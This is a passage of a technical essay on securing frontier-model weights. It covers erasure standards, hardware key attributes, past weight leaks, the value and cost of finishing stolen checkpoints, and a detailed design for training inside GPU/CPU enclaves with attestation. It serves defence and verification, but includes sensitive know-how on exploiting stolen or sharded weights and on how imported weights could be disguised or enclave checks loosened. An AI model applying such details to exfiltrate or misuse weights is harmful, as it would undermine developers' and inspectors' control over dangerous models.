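The July 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the US standards agency NIST's guide to erasing storage devices, says organisations should not rely on cryptographic erase if they stored sensitive data on a device and enabled encryption only later, without properly erasing the device in between, or if they don't know whether they did this. The final version (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), published that September, replaced NIST's 2014 guide. According to a summary by BitRaser, which sells erasure software, the final version allows cryptographic erase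 only where all the sensitive data on the device has been encrypted, and plaintext needs some other treatment.

The rule exists because a solid-state drive has more memory cells than its owner can address, and it moves data around so that the cells wear evenly. NIST gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of memory, of which the user can reach 900 GB. When the owner turns on encryption and rewrites every file, old plaintext may survive in the other 124 GB. Destroying the key later doesn't make that plaintext unreadable, because it was never encrypted.

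The second prohibition is more useful for judging a claim about weights. An organisation that doesn't know what was on a drive before encryption has to assume that plaintext remains and choose another method, even though nobody has shown that any does. The draft also advises against trusting cryptographic erase on a device with backed-up keys unless the organisation is highly confident about where those keys went.

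NIST's rule concerns a single device that its owner has in hand. If in doubt, the owner can destroy it. An inspector asking about Heron has the same doubt about the period before encryption, but a leftover copy could be on any device, and destroying the production servers wouldn't remove a copy stored elsewhere.

### Keys that keep a record of their past

Hardware security modules and smart cards store cryptographic keys and use them without revealing them. PKCS #11, a standard from the industry body OASIS, defines how software communicates with these devices. Version 3.1, from 2023, gives every secret key some attributes that describe its present state and others that describe its past.

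If CKA_EXTRACTABLE is false, the device will not export the key now, even in encrypted form. CKA_LOCAL and CKA_NEVER_EXTRACTABLE describe the key's history. CKA_LOCAL is true only if the device generated the key, or if the key is a copy of one that the device generated. CKA_NEVER_EXTRACTABLE is true only if the key has never been extractable. All three keys in the table are equally hard to export today.

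| How the key got there | Extractable now | CKA_LOCAL | CKA_NEVER_EXTRACTABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device generated it and never allowed extraction | No | True | True |
| The device generated it as extractable, and the owner later made a non-extractable copy | No | True | False |
| The owner imported it and switched extraction off | No | False | False |

The settings can change in only one direction. An owner can copy an extractable key as a non-extractable one, but not the reverse, and the copy's CKA_NEVER_EXTRACTABLE stays false. The extractable original remains on the device until the owner destroys it. An imported key gets false for both historical attributes, however carefully the owner treats it afterwards.

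A value of false means only that a second copy could exist. The owner of an imported key may have destroyed every other copy, and the attribute would still be false, because the device has no record of the key before it was imported. This seems the right way to treat weights that a developer trained unencrypted and encrypted later. A weights file has no such attribute, but if it had one, Heron's would be false too. Only a system that had held the weights since they were random numbers could correctly set it to true.

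Proof that a key has always been protected doesn't show that the weights it encrypts have been. At the top two levels of RAND's security scale, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, the key that encrypts the weights must be generated and stored inside the enclave. Heron's developer could meet that requirement on 13 July and show an inspector a key that has never left protected hardware. But the key would have been created that day, when the weights had already been in plaintext for about five months.

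### Models that left their owners' control

Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in 2023. If Meta had then encrypted all its own copies, the ones people had already downloaded would still have worked.

The second well-known case began in January 2024, when a model called "miqu" appeared on the web forum 4chan. People who ran it were impressed and argued about its origin, which they couldn't determine even with the complete file. VentureBeat reported that some thought the French company Mistral had leaked its own model on purpose, while others suspected an employee or a customer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, settled the question in a post on X. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and said the file was a watermarked version of an old model. A watermark can help an owner trace a leak to a recipient, but it doesn't stop anyone from running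 the model.

Better security on Meta's and Mistral's own servers would not have prevented these leaks, because the companies had given out the copies that leaked. Both leaks are known only because somebody published the weights. A foreign intelligence service with a copy of a frontier model has good reason to keep it secret, and so does a developer hiding a copy from an inspector. The public record is therefore a poor guide to how often secret copying happens.

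A case from April 2026 shows how access to a model differs from possession of its weights. Anthropic had limited a preview of its Claude Mythos model to about 40 companies. *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Dangerous New Mythos AI* (Landymore) cites a Bloomberg report that a small group of Discord users gained access to the model on the day it was announced. Anthropic said it was investigating. Fortune (2026) called the incident a leak and quoted David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who was not surprised. Given the number of companies, he reckoned that thousands of people probably had access.

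Access through an account or preview ends when the provider shuts it down, and the intruders keep only the answers they saved. If they had taken the weights, closing accounts would not have stopped them from running the model. Locking weights to hardware is meant to let the owner switch off any use of a model, as the provider could with the Mythos preview, but it works only for the locked copy.

### Do old copies matter?

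A hidden copy of a model may stay useful even after newer models replace it, as the miqu leak suggests. The leaked file was a compressed version of a model that Mistral had trained on top of Meta's Llama 2, and Mensch was already calling the model old by the time of the leak. Yet The Decoder reported that in most of the first community tests it did as well as or better than Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, and on one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4. Informal tests in the first days after a leak are not very reliable, but people still treated the file as worth using.

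How much value a stolen model loses over time also depends on who is judging it. A competitor cares whether the model is better than what it could build or buy. That advantage shrinks, and how fast it shrinks largely determines how early encryption has to begin. Governments that agree to restrict a model because it can help design a weapon care about what the model can do. A copy that could help design a weapon in June can still do so three years later, though this may matter less by then if open models have caught up or defences have improved.

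### A thief still needs chips

If governments track AI chips closely, it might seem that a hidden copy would have nowhere to run.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and proposals to monitor training are built around large clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a regime against large training runs could leave out data centres with only a few AI chips, though it warns that a determined state might spread a run over many smaller sites. Someone who has a copy of a finished model doesn't need to train one. With most of its weights stored at 4 bits and the rest at higher precision, as in Beam's smallest version, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 0.6 TB. Four B200s have 768 GB of memory in total, enough to hold the model with some room to work in, and a standard server contains eight. A hidden copy could therefore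 run in a data centre small enough for a training agreement to reasonably leave out.

Chips limit what the holder of a hidden copy can do with it. One server can answer questions for a small team, and a team of weapons designers or hackers may need no more than that, but it can't serve millions of customers or run a huge number of AI agents. Tracking chips reduces the damage a hidden copy can do, and tracking every server would reduce it a great deal. But an inspector who has counted every large cluster in the country still doesn't know whether someone has kept a copy of the weights on a drive.

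### What later encryption does achieve

Encrypting the weights in July is still worth doing, because it limits copying from then on. Before 13 July, anyone with the right permissions on a storage system could copy Heron. After that date, a copy of the encrypted file is useless outside approved enclaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key management service to decrypt weights, so that the developer can trace illicit uses. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when an enclave needs the key, so that an intruder who breaks in at other times may be unable to reach it.

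Locking also limits what a hidden copy can contain. If the developer keeps improving Heron and does all of that work inside enclaves, the engineer's drive still holds the version of 10 June. He may be able to train that version further himself, but he doesn't get the developer's later improvements. An inspector can't rule out a hidden copy, but can say with some confidence that it is no newer than the last version that existed in plaintext.

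The benefit against ordinary theft can be large. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that somebody steals a plaintext copy of Heron. The model spends about five months in its plaintext window and then two years in service. If the developer never encrypts it, the chance of at least one theft over the 29 months is

1 − 0.99²⁹ ≈ 25%

If the developer locks the weights after five months, and the lock is perfect, the chance is

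1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

The numbers are invented and no protection is perfect, but a developer worried about theft should be pleased with a result like this. An inspector worried about the developer gains much less. A thief has to find an opening, and two extra years give him more chances. The developer had all the access it needed from the first day and could have made a copy at any time in those five months. Nothing it does after July will lower the 5% or the inspector's 20%. To lower either figure, it would have had to start encrypting earlier in the run.

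## Deciding how early in training encryption must begin

A developer can begin encrypting model weights at deployment, at the end of training, when it saves the first checkpoint, or before the first training step. Starting earlier leaves fewer plaintext copies but makes everyday work harder. Whether an earlier start is worthwhile depends largely on what someone could do with a copy of the weights from each stage of training.

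### Four places to start

| Encryption starts | Copies from the inventory that stay exposed | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| At deployment | All of them, except those on the machines that serve customers | Little. Production has to run on approved hardware. |
| At the end of training | Everything made before the last training step, including backups and retired disks, unless the developer finds and erases it | Evaluators, interpretability researchers and outside testers have to work through enclaves or restricted interfaces. |
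| At each stored checkpoint | GPU and host memory, in-memory checkpoints, crash dumps, reinforcement-learning replicas, whatever evaluators load | Recovery from a crash depends on a key service, and losing the key means losing the checkpoints. |
| At initialisation, inside enclaves | None outside the enclaves, if the hardware holds and the approved code doesn't leak | Debuggers, quick code changes, free access for researchers and some speed |

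Heron's unencrypted window lasted 158 days. Waiting until the release on 3 August to encrypt the weights would have made it at least 168 days. Encrypting every copy on 15 June, the day after training ended, would have cut it to 119.

Encrypting each checkpoint as well wouldn't have shortened those 119 days, because the weights would still have been readable in memory throughout. It would have removed the longest-lasting unencrypted copies, which helps against someone who steals a disk or breaks into the storage system. It does much less against administrators of the training machines, who can read the decrypted checkpoint each time the run resumes. The training job has to encrypt the data before writing it, because writing plaintext and encrypting the file afterwards leaves the remnants on solid-state drives that NIST warns about.

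### How a model improves during training

A copy of the weights from the first days of training is worth almost nothing, but the value of later copies can rise quickly. *How2Everything* (2026) scores the practical instructions that models write, and its tests include checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The version with 7 billion weights scored 0.09 after 9,000 training steps, 2.61 after 46,000, 7.10 after 187,000 and 8.84 after 743,000. Someone who stole the checkpoint at step 187,000 would therefore have had four fifths of the final score after a quarter of the steps. The version with 1 billion weights reached only 1.59 over the whole of pretraining, then rose to 6.39 in the next stage, so on this test its pretraining checkpoints would have been of little use to a thief.

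Such scores tend to understate how useful a checkpoint is to a thief, because developers often keep the learning rate high for most of pretraining and lower it near the end. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run over 7.1 trillion tokens in which the rate stayed at 0.0004 for most of the time and then fell towards 0.00004. A high rate makes fast progress but keeps moving the weights past their best values, and lowering it lets them settle. *EvoLM* (2025) found that checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a run of 160 billion did consistently worse, in both general tests and maths, than models trained to completion on the same number of tokens. A thief can lower the learning rate himself, and a fairly short extra run would probably recover much of the difference.

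Base-model training now often ends with a separate stage called midtraining. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for a phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes general text with more specialised material, such as code, maths and instructions. Midtraining is short but has a large effect. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes OLMo 2's successor, whose checkpoints are public. The version with 32 billion weights scored 48.4 on a set of maths tests after pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens, and 69.7 after two midtraining runs of 100 billion tokens each were merged by averaging their weights.

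Post-training of this model began with supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, followed by preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning. The table shows how the scores changed. AIME 2025 is a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians and is much harder than the tests for base models.

| Stage of Olmo 3 32B | GPU hours | Maths tests for base models | AIME 2025 | Safety tests |
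|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 977,000 | 48.4 | – | – |
| Midtraining | 37,000 | 69.7 | – | – |
| Training on long texts | 25,000 | 61.4 | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9,200 | – | 66.2 | 64.8 |
| Preference tuning | 1,200 | – | 70.7 | 65.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27,000 | – | 72.5 | 68.8 |
| Extended reinforcement learning | 113,000 | – | 78.1 | 83.6 |

A GPU hour is one GPU working for one hour. The figures in the table are calculated from the days and numbers of GPUs that Ettinger and colleagues report. The fine-tuning and preference tuning figures each cover a single run, although the team tried several settings. The figure for the first round of reinforcement learning assumes that it used 224 GPUs, as the extended round did.

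After supervised fine-tuning, the model already had 85% of its final AIME score, while most of the improvement on safety tests came in the last round. A copy stolen in the middle of post-training may therefore be nearly as able as the released model and more willing to help with something harmful. (A thief with the released weights could also try to train the caution out of them, but with the earlier copy there is less to remove.)

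A model's capabilities don't always improve steadily during training. Liu and colleagues' model scored 77.1 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after midtraining, then fell to 62.8 while learning to handle long texts. Training on about 20 billion tokens of maths, code and reasoning data, 0.3% of the amount used in pretraining, then raised the score to 81.5. The newest checkpoint therefore isn't always the best one to steal, and a thief may be able to repair a checkpoint that looks damaged with little further training.

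### What it costs to finish a stolen checkpoint

RAND notes that a thief who only wants to run a stolen model might be able to infer its architecture from the structure of the weights. Finishing a partly trained model also requires training data, working training software and many more GPUs than running one. The optimiser's running averages make up much of a full checkpoint, but they are dispensable. Liu and colleagues reset theirs before the long-text stage and continued training, so a thief who takes only the 2 TB of 16-bit weights from a trillion-parameter run can probably continue training from them.

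The computing cost is easy to work out if the developer has published its figures. Let P be the GPU hours for all of pretraining, p the fraction already done when the thief takes the copy, and L the hours for all later stages. Then

cost of finishing = (1 − p) × P + L

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. These add up to the stated total of 2,788,000, and the pretraining figure also matches the reported 180,000 hours per trillion tokens over 14.8 trillion tokens. At the assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the whole run cost $5.6 million. For a thief with a checkpoint from the end of pretraining, p is 1, and

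0 × 2,664,000 + 124,000 = 124,000 GPU hours, or $248,000

That is 4.4% of the total. With a checkpoint from halfway through pretraining, he would need 1,456,000 hours, or $2.9 million, which would still save him almost half the cost. A developer that encrypted such a model only after post-training would have left the product of nearly all its training spending in plaintext until then.

The 5,000 hours slightly understate the compute behind V3's post-training, because DeepSeek took V3's reasoning skills partly from its separate R1 models, whose training isn't in the total. But post-training can still take far less compute than pretraining. In 2026, *EngGPT2* reported about 235,000 GPU hours of pretraining and 4,000 of post-training.

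### Larger budgets for reinforcement learning

Many developers now spend much more on post-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the model's pretraining cost. At 10% of V3's pretraining, post-training would take 266,000 GPU hours and cost $533,000, over 50 times the 2024 figure. Taking an Olmo 3 checkpoint from the end of pretraining to the first release would require about 99,000 GPU hours, a tenth of what pretraining took. The extended round of reinforcement learning raises that to 212,000, more than a fifth.

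Reinforcement learning's share of training compute may rise further. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates how best to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning grew from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. These models are tiny, so extending the trend to a trillion weights would be a guess. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which is more theoretical, finds that pretraining keeps the largest share and that the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. At 28% of the total, reinforcement learning on top of V3's pretraining would take 1,036,000 GPU hours, or $2.1 million.

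As post-training takes a larger share of computing, a pretraining checkpoint becomes less complete, and more of the value shifts to copies made during post-training, which are also the most numerous. If DeepSeek had moved V3 into enclaves at the start of post-training, only 0.2% of its computing would have gone into improvements that never existed in plaintext. For a model that spent 28% of its computing on reinforcement learning, the share would be 28%. Starting encryption at post-training has therefore become a sensible compromise for a developer whose main worry is competitors. However, it doesn't protect the base model, and a thief who can pay $2 million can do the post-training himself.

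Someone who steals a partly trained model needs good data and practice environments, as well as money, to finish training it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of its post-training gains to better data and environments, used with an ordinary training method. DeepSeek-V3.2's reinforcement learning used over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts. An outside thief who gets only the weights has to build their own environments, which takes skilled people and time. An insider can copy the environments along with the weights, and a developer hiding a copy from an inspector already has them.

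Companies have successfully finished each other's models. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a coding-tool company, started with Kimi K2.5, another company's model with 1.04 trillion weights that anyone can download. Cursor trained it further on code and then used large-scale reinforcement learning. The resulting model scored 73.7 on a multilingual test of software engineering, which Cursor considers comparable to the best systems of the time. Cursor could build realistic tasks from its own codebase and product, advantages that a criminal group wouldn't have but a rival AI company or a determined state might.

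Someone who needs a model with only one skill can spend far less on post-training. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trained a model to research questions and write up the answers for about $1,700, including 750 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. An earlier project with similar results cost over $30,000. Large post-training budgets mostly pay for a broad range of skills, which a weapons programme may not need.

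### How fast a copy ages

The Olmo models show how outdated a model can become in one generation. Ettinger and colleagues compare the finished 32-billion-weight versions of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1, which came out about nine months apart.

| Test | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 0.9 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10.6 | 83.3 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 77.1 | 86.4 |
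| PopQA (facts about the world) | 37.2 | 30.9 |

A stolen copy of the older model would have been far worse than the newer model for maths and programming, but still better for looking up facts.

Most of the gap in maths seems to come from training after pretraining. The two base models' scores on the maths tests for base models differed only modestly, at 53.9 and 61.9. The newer one was then trained to reason at length before answering. Anyone holding the older base model could try the newer methods on it, especially if those methods are public, as Olmo's are. They might not catch up completely, because Ettinger and colleagues had already included reasoning examples in midtraining. But a copy stays useful for longer if its holder keeps training it.

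A stolen copy of a leading closed model should be compared with the models anyone can download for free. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by December DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with public weights, performed comparably on several reasoning tests. A thief with GPT-5 would have had about four months' advantage on those tests. The advantage would have lasted longer in agentic work (long tasks in which the model uses tools), where DeepSeek said open models still lagged markedly. DeepSeek also thought the overall gap between closed and open models was widening.

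A half-life of six months is a reasonable guess for the commercial value of a stolen copy. After t months, the remaining share is

(1/2)^(t/6)

which comes to 25% after one year and 6% after two. The right figure will vary by skill and by year, and a model that can do something no open model can do may hold its value much longer. Still, a company protecting its lead can reasonably worry less about a two-year-old checkpoint.

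The formula doesn't apply to danger, since a copy that can help design a weapon keeps that ability when better models come out. A stolen copy can even become more dangerous, because the holder can train it with newer methods and give it better tools. A model that fell just short of a dangerous ability at the time of the theft may therefore acquire it later.

### Ancestors and teachers

Developers often start a new model from an old one. DeepSeek built V3.2 from a checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus, with 946 billion tokens of further pretraining and then new post-training. An experimental version that had the further pretraining but kept the old post-training strategy performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus in tests.

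Suppose a developer did all of this later work inside enclaves but had trained the parent in plaintext. The new weights would never have existed outside an enclave, but anyone with an old copy of the parent would have a model about as good as the experimental version. The enclaves would protect only the later improvements. Weights derived from a plaintext ancestor should carry a permanent mark, just as a PKCS #11 key keeps a record that it was once extractable.

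A developer can avoid the mark by generating the initial random numbers inside an enclave and paying for pretraining again. That would cost $5.3 million at DeepSeek-V3's scale. It can cost far more for frontier models, and RAND cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, already an old model. The added cost is lowest when the developer was going to start from scratch anyway. Every model it later derives from that one inside enclaves also avoids the mark. Until then, the developer should record a hash of the weights each run started from and claim protection only for what it has added since.

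Ability can also pass from one model to another without any shared weights. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as maths, coding and agentic tasks, then trained a single model to imitate them. DeepSeek-V3.2 used specialists in a similar way. Models trained on the specialists' output scored only slightly below them, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. A stolen maths specialist may therefore be nearly as good at maths as the final model. If the specialists are in plaintext, training the final model in an enclave protects much less than it appears to. The enclaves have to cover every model in the family, including the specialists.

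### Compressed copies and single shards

A quantised copy should count as a full copy. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages that took about 53,000 GPU hours to train, including eight to convert its weights to 8-bit. Anyone with brief access to the plaintext weights can make such a copy, so the conversion has to take place inside the enclave as well. Cursor did its continued pretraining of Kimi K2.5 in an 8-bit format, which suggests that a thief could also improve an 8-bit copy through further training.

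A single shard is usually worth much less. In Liu and colleagues' model, most layers contain 64 small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to six of them. During training, each of eight GPUs held eight of the 64. If the router chose at random, a thief with one GPU's share would on average have

6 × 8 / 64 = 0.75

of the six experts a token needs, and he would have the same problem in 26 layers in a row. The model would produce nonsense.

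Shards become dangerous when combined, and they don't have to come from the same training step. Ettinger and colleagues made their final base model by averaging three checkpoints from steps 10,000, 11,000 and 11,921 of one run. If weights from different steps can be averaged without spoiling the model, a thief who collects shards over several days late in a run can probably fit them together. The developer should therefore ask how many shards one person can reach. An administrator with access to one machine may have an eighth of a model or all of it, depending on how the software divides the work.

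### Dangers that surface after training

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest protecting dangerous models from the start of pretraining, but nobody can test a model for dangerous capabilities before it exists. Evaluators may find a dangerous capability in the last weeks of training, after the weights have been unencrypted for months. They may also miss one, and someone may discover a year later that a little extra training brings it out. If the developer encrypts its own copies then, that won't protect any copies that have already been stolen.

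RAND suggests that developers could apply security measures by default to potentially risky models they have not yet assessed. For training, this means using forecasts to decide when encryption must begin. Developers can base these forecasts on the previous model's test results, the planned amount of computing, and early measurements during the run. Cursor gave a smaller model three different amounts of extra pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning, and found that a lower loss before reinforcement learning predicted a better result after it. A developer who sees the loss falling faster than expected has some warning that the model may be more capable than forecast, though a low average loss doesn't show which particular skills will emerge.

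Training in plaintext is the riskier mistake because it may be impossible to undo. If a developer trains in enclaves and the model turns out to be harmless, it has wasted some money and frustrated its researchers, but it can decrypt the weights the same day. If it trains in plaintext and the model turns out to be dangerous, it can't take back copies that may already have left its systems. This favours starting in enclaves whenever a run is likely to go well beyond the last model that passed its tests. If an inspector will later need assurance that no plaintext copy exists, only the earliest of the four starting points, initialisation, can provide it. Heron's developer would have had to choose by 12 January, when the weights were still random numbers.

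## Training a model inside enclaves, step by step

Suppose Heron's developer decides that its next model, Egret (also invented), will never exist in plaintext outside an enclave. Egret will have a trillion weights, and from their random initialization through deployment to paying customers, every program that touches them will have to run on hardware that can show what code it is running. The developer can buy most of the parts, but combining them for a large training run is harder because their designers focused mostly on inference and on customers who want to hide data from a cloud company.

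### CPU and GPU enclaves

On current hardware the main enclave is a confidential virtual machine, a complete guest operating system whose memory the CPU encrypts. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The server's own operating system can start and stop the guest but doesn't have the key to its memory. NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode are then attached to the guest. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe how the CPU enclave loads the GPU driver, handles the network and issues commands, while the GPUs do the training. Only the CPU and GPU packages are trusted, so anything that travels between them needs encryption and a tag that reveals tampering.

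*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) traces these paths on a server with Intel TDX and eight B200s. Data crosses the PCIe link between CPU and GPU through bounce buffers in shared memory. One side encrypts a block and writes it to a buffer, and the other side fetches and decrypts it. Commands to the GPU have their own encrypted channel. Traffic between GPUs goes over NVIDIA's fast NVLink connection, which has its own encryption.

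Confidential mode also stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly. Data for another server has to go from the GPU to the CPU enclave, across the network to a second CPU enclave, and then to the GPU there. Perplexity's method of writing new weights straight into the memory of remote GPUs therefore wouldn't work. Asad and Grunseid expect a newer standard, TDISP, to bring network cards inside the protected area, but the necessary hardware and drivers weren't yet available for their system.

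### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

| NVIDIA generation | Largest protected group | NVLink between its GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Eight GPUs and four switches, in "Protected PCIe" mode | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (HGX B200, B300) | Eight GPUs | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

NVIDIA left NVLink encryption out of Hopper's eight-GPU mode to make it faster. Someone who tapped those links could read gradients and weights, so anyone making a claim about a model trained on Hopper should specify which mode the GPUs were in.

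Hardware support can also arrive well before working software. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that NVLink disappeared when he put eight GPUs into a confidential virtual machine. Someone replied that encrypted NVLink for the B200 would come in a later release. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had it running. Rubin, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, extends the protected group to a whole rack. VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every connection inside the rack.

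Even a rack is small next to a frontier run. Egret's weights and training state take up 14 TB, and a B200 has 192 GB of memory, so a single copy needs at least

14,000 / 192 ≈ 73 GPUs

or ten eight-GPU servers. The developer has to join many enclaves together and protect the network between them itself. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* puts network connections and storage outside what its reference design protects.

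### Designs that don't trust the host CPU

*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes ITX, a system that puts the enclave entirely inside an AI chip from the British company Graphcore. This avoids having to trust a guest operating system, which is a lot of software. ITX was tested on training jobs. The developer compiles a job in a clean room, encrypts it and uploads it to an ordinary server. The compiled program fixes every data transfer in advance, and the server only passes along encrypted blocks of at most 1 KB. A separate security chip signs an attestation, and the developer and the data owners release their keys after checking it.

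The prototype had two processors on one board and left the links between them unencrypted. Each processor had about 900 MB of memory, so Egret's training state would fill more than 15,000 of them. ITX is now useful mainly for how it handled keys and checkpoints.

*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) does something similar on Huawei's Ascend 910A by changing only its firmware and software. The host loses access to the chip's memory before the chip decrypts anything, and the chip encrypts the results before restoring access. The chip also checks the list of operations before running them, since a malicious host could add one that copies the model out. Standard PyTorch programs work without changes. But the reported tests were of inference, with models of up to 13 billion weights, and one chip had too little memory for a 70-billion-weight model. The design is still worth following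 because an agreement that relies on enclaves will need good ones on Huawei chips if Chinese developers train models on them.

### Auditing and building the code

Before Egret's run starts, reviewers read the training code and look for every way the weights could get out, such as save functions, logs, debugging hooks and network connections. Someone then builds the code into a disk image, signs it and adds its hash to the approved list.

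The built program may differ from the source, so a clean audit isn't enough. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if one party controls the build, the others can't trust the result. The best solution is a reproducible build, in which several parties build the same source separately and compare hashes. Every stage, including the compiler, the container and the enclave image, has to produce identical output. If that isn't possible, reviewers can use analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or use an image that a trusted third party built.

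The size of machine-learning software is a serious obstacle. RAND thinks popular platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software. The developer would have to strip one down or write its own.

A mismatch between two builders' hashes is easy to see. Most mismatches will have ordinary causes, such as a timestamp or a different compiler version, but the developer should treat each as tampering until someone explains it. Settings are more dangerous because an approved program might have an option to save unencrypted files, or might download an extra package when it starts, and the image's hash would still match. ITX's attestation covers both the chip's state and a manifest describing the job. Egret's attestation should cover every setting, and the image should be unable to fetch new code.

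### Starting up and attesting

*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) combines CPU and GPU attestation in a workable order. The CPU measures the firmware as the guest starts, and the chain of measurements continues through the operating system to a small measuring module in its kernel. The module has each GPU attested in turn, and the request includes a fresh random number so that an old report can't be reused. The GPU signs its report with a key it derives at start-up. The verifier follows the certificates back to NVIDIA, checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked them, and compares the GPU's firmware and driver with NVIDIA's published values. The guest sends the CPU and GPU reports to the key service only after these checks pass.

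The key service needs reports from both the CPU and the GPU. If it checked only the CPU's report, an operator could attach a device that imitates a GPU and records whatever it receives.

The most common failure will be a harmless one in which someone updates a driver, the measurements change, and the key service does not release the keys. On a cluster of hundreds of servers this could happen every week, and tired engineers will want to loosen the list of approved measurements.

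A key service can also accept a machine it should reject. For example, Asad and Grunseid had to switch on a GPU debug mode to trace individual commands, and Egret's key service should refuse any GPU in that mode. If it doesn't, training still runs normally and nobody notices. Before the run, the developer should therefore check that the service refuses a GPU in debug mode, an outdated driver and an altered image.

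### Releasing the data keys

The training data is encrypted in ordinary storage, and the key service releases its keys to enclaves that pass attestation. Making a key readable by a whole confidential virtual machine can also expose it to the cluster's administrator. Many clusters use Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, and Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and act there with full privileges.

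Their remedy is to measure the training program as well and give keys only to that program. They also disable memory dumps in the guest, so crashes no longer leave copies of the weights. Egret's developer could go further and leave remote command lines out of the image. This kind of intrusion would appear as an unexpected session in the cluster's management log. The same administrator may be able to edit that log, so a copy should be kept somewhere he can't reach.

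Much of Egret's training data is probably public text, so keeping it secret is less important than recording what the model was trained on, especially the output of any teacher model whose weights exist in plaintext. The enclave can sign a hash of every dataset it opens, which at least gives an inspector a list of datasets to ask about.

### Drawing the first weights

One enclave draws a random seed from the CPU's hardware generator and sends it to the others over encrypted connections. Each enclave then uses the seed to fill its own shard with random numbers. They share a seed because data-parallel replicas have to start out identical.

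Generating the random starting weights inside the enclaves rules out starting from a model that was already trained outside them. The starting weights don't need to be secret. In ITX, the developer encrypts the starting weights and uploads them. That suits a developer who distrusts a cloud company, but an inspector couldn't tell whether the file held random numbers or a model that had been in plaintext for three months. Egret's code should therefore have no function for importing weights at step zero.

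If it does have one and someone uses it, the first training steps should give it away. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a model that knows nothing gives each of them roughly equal probability, so its loss is about

ln(128,000) ≈ 11.8

A model that had already been trained would start with a far lower loss than an untrained one, perhaps around 2. Someone cheating carefully could scramble the last layer to raise the initial loss, but the loss would then fall suspiciously fast. The enclave should sign the loss record from the first step.

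### Training across encrypted links

After each step the GPUs have to combine their gradients, usually by passing them around a ring. Lee and colleagues explain that, with encryption, each GPU encrypts a piece of its gradients and sends it to its neighbour, which decrypts it, adds its own gradients, encrypts the sum and passes it on. The completed sums then go round the ring again to reach every GPU. With n GPUs this takes 2 × (n − 1) rounds, or 14 for eight GPUs, and every round involves encryption and decryption. Asad and Grunseid found that the added work slowed training on one server by 10 to 13% at 16-bit precision.

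Before two servers open an encrypted connection, their CPU enclaves check each other's attestation. This stops an attacker from stealing the weights by adding a machine to the list that receives reinforcement-learning updates. The new machine receives updates only if it runs the approved image, in which case its copy is as well protected as the others.

The most likely fault here is a communication library that falls back to an unencrypted connection without warning after a configuration error. Training continues, perhaps a little faster. The developer can check for this by recording a sample of network traffic and trying to compress it. Weights and gradients usually compress a little, while properly encrypted data doesn't. The test works for accidents, but it won't catch someone who sends the weights out encrypted with their own key.

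### Sealing checkpoints

At each save, every enclave encrypts its shard and writes the result to ordinary storage. The key has to come from inside an enclave and stay there. A small group of key enclaves can generate one run key, K, at the start and derive the rest from it:

checkpoint key = KDF(K, attempt, step, shard)

KDF is a key derivation function, which turns a secret and some labels into a new key. Someone who learns one checkpoint key can't use it to work out K or the other checkpoint keys. The attempt number goes up by one whenever the run restarts.

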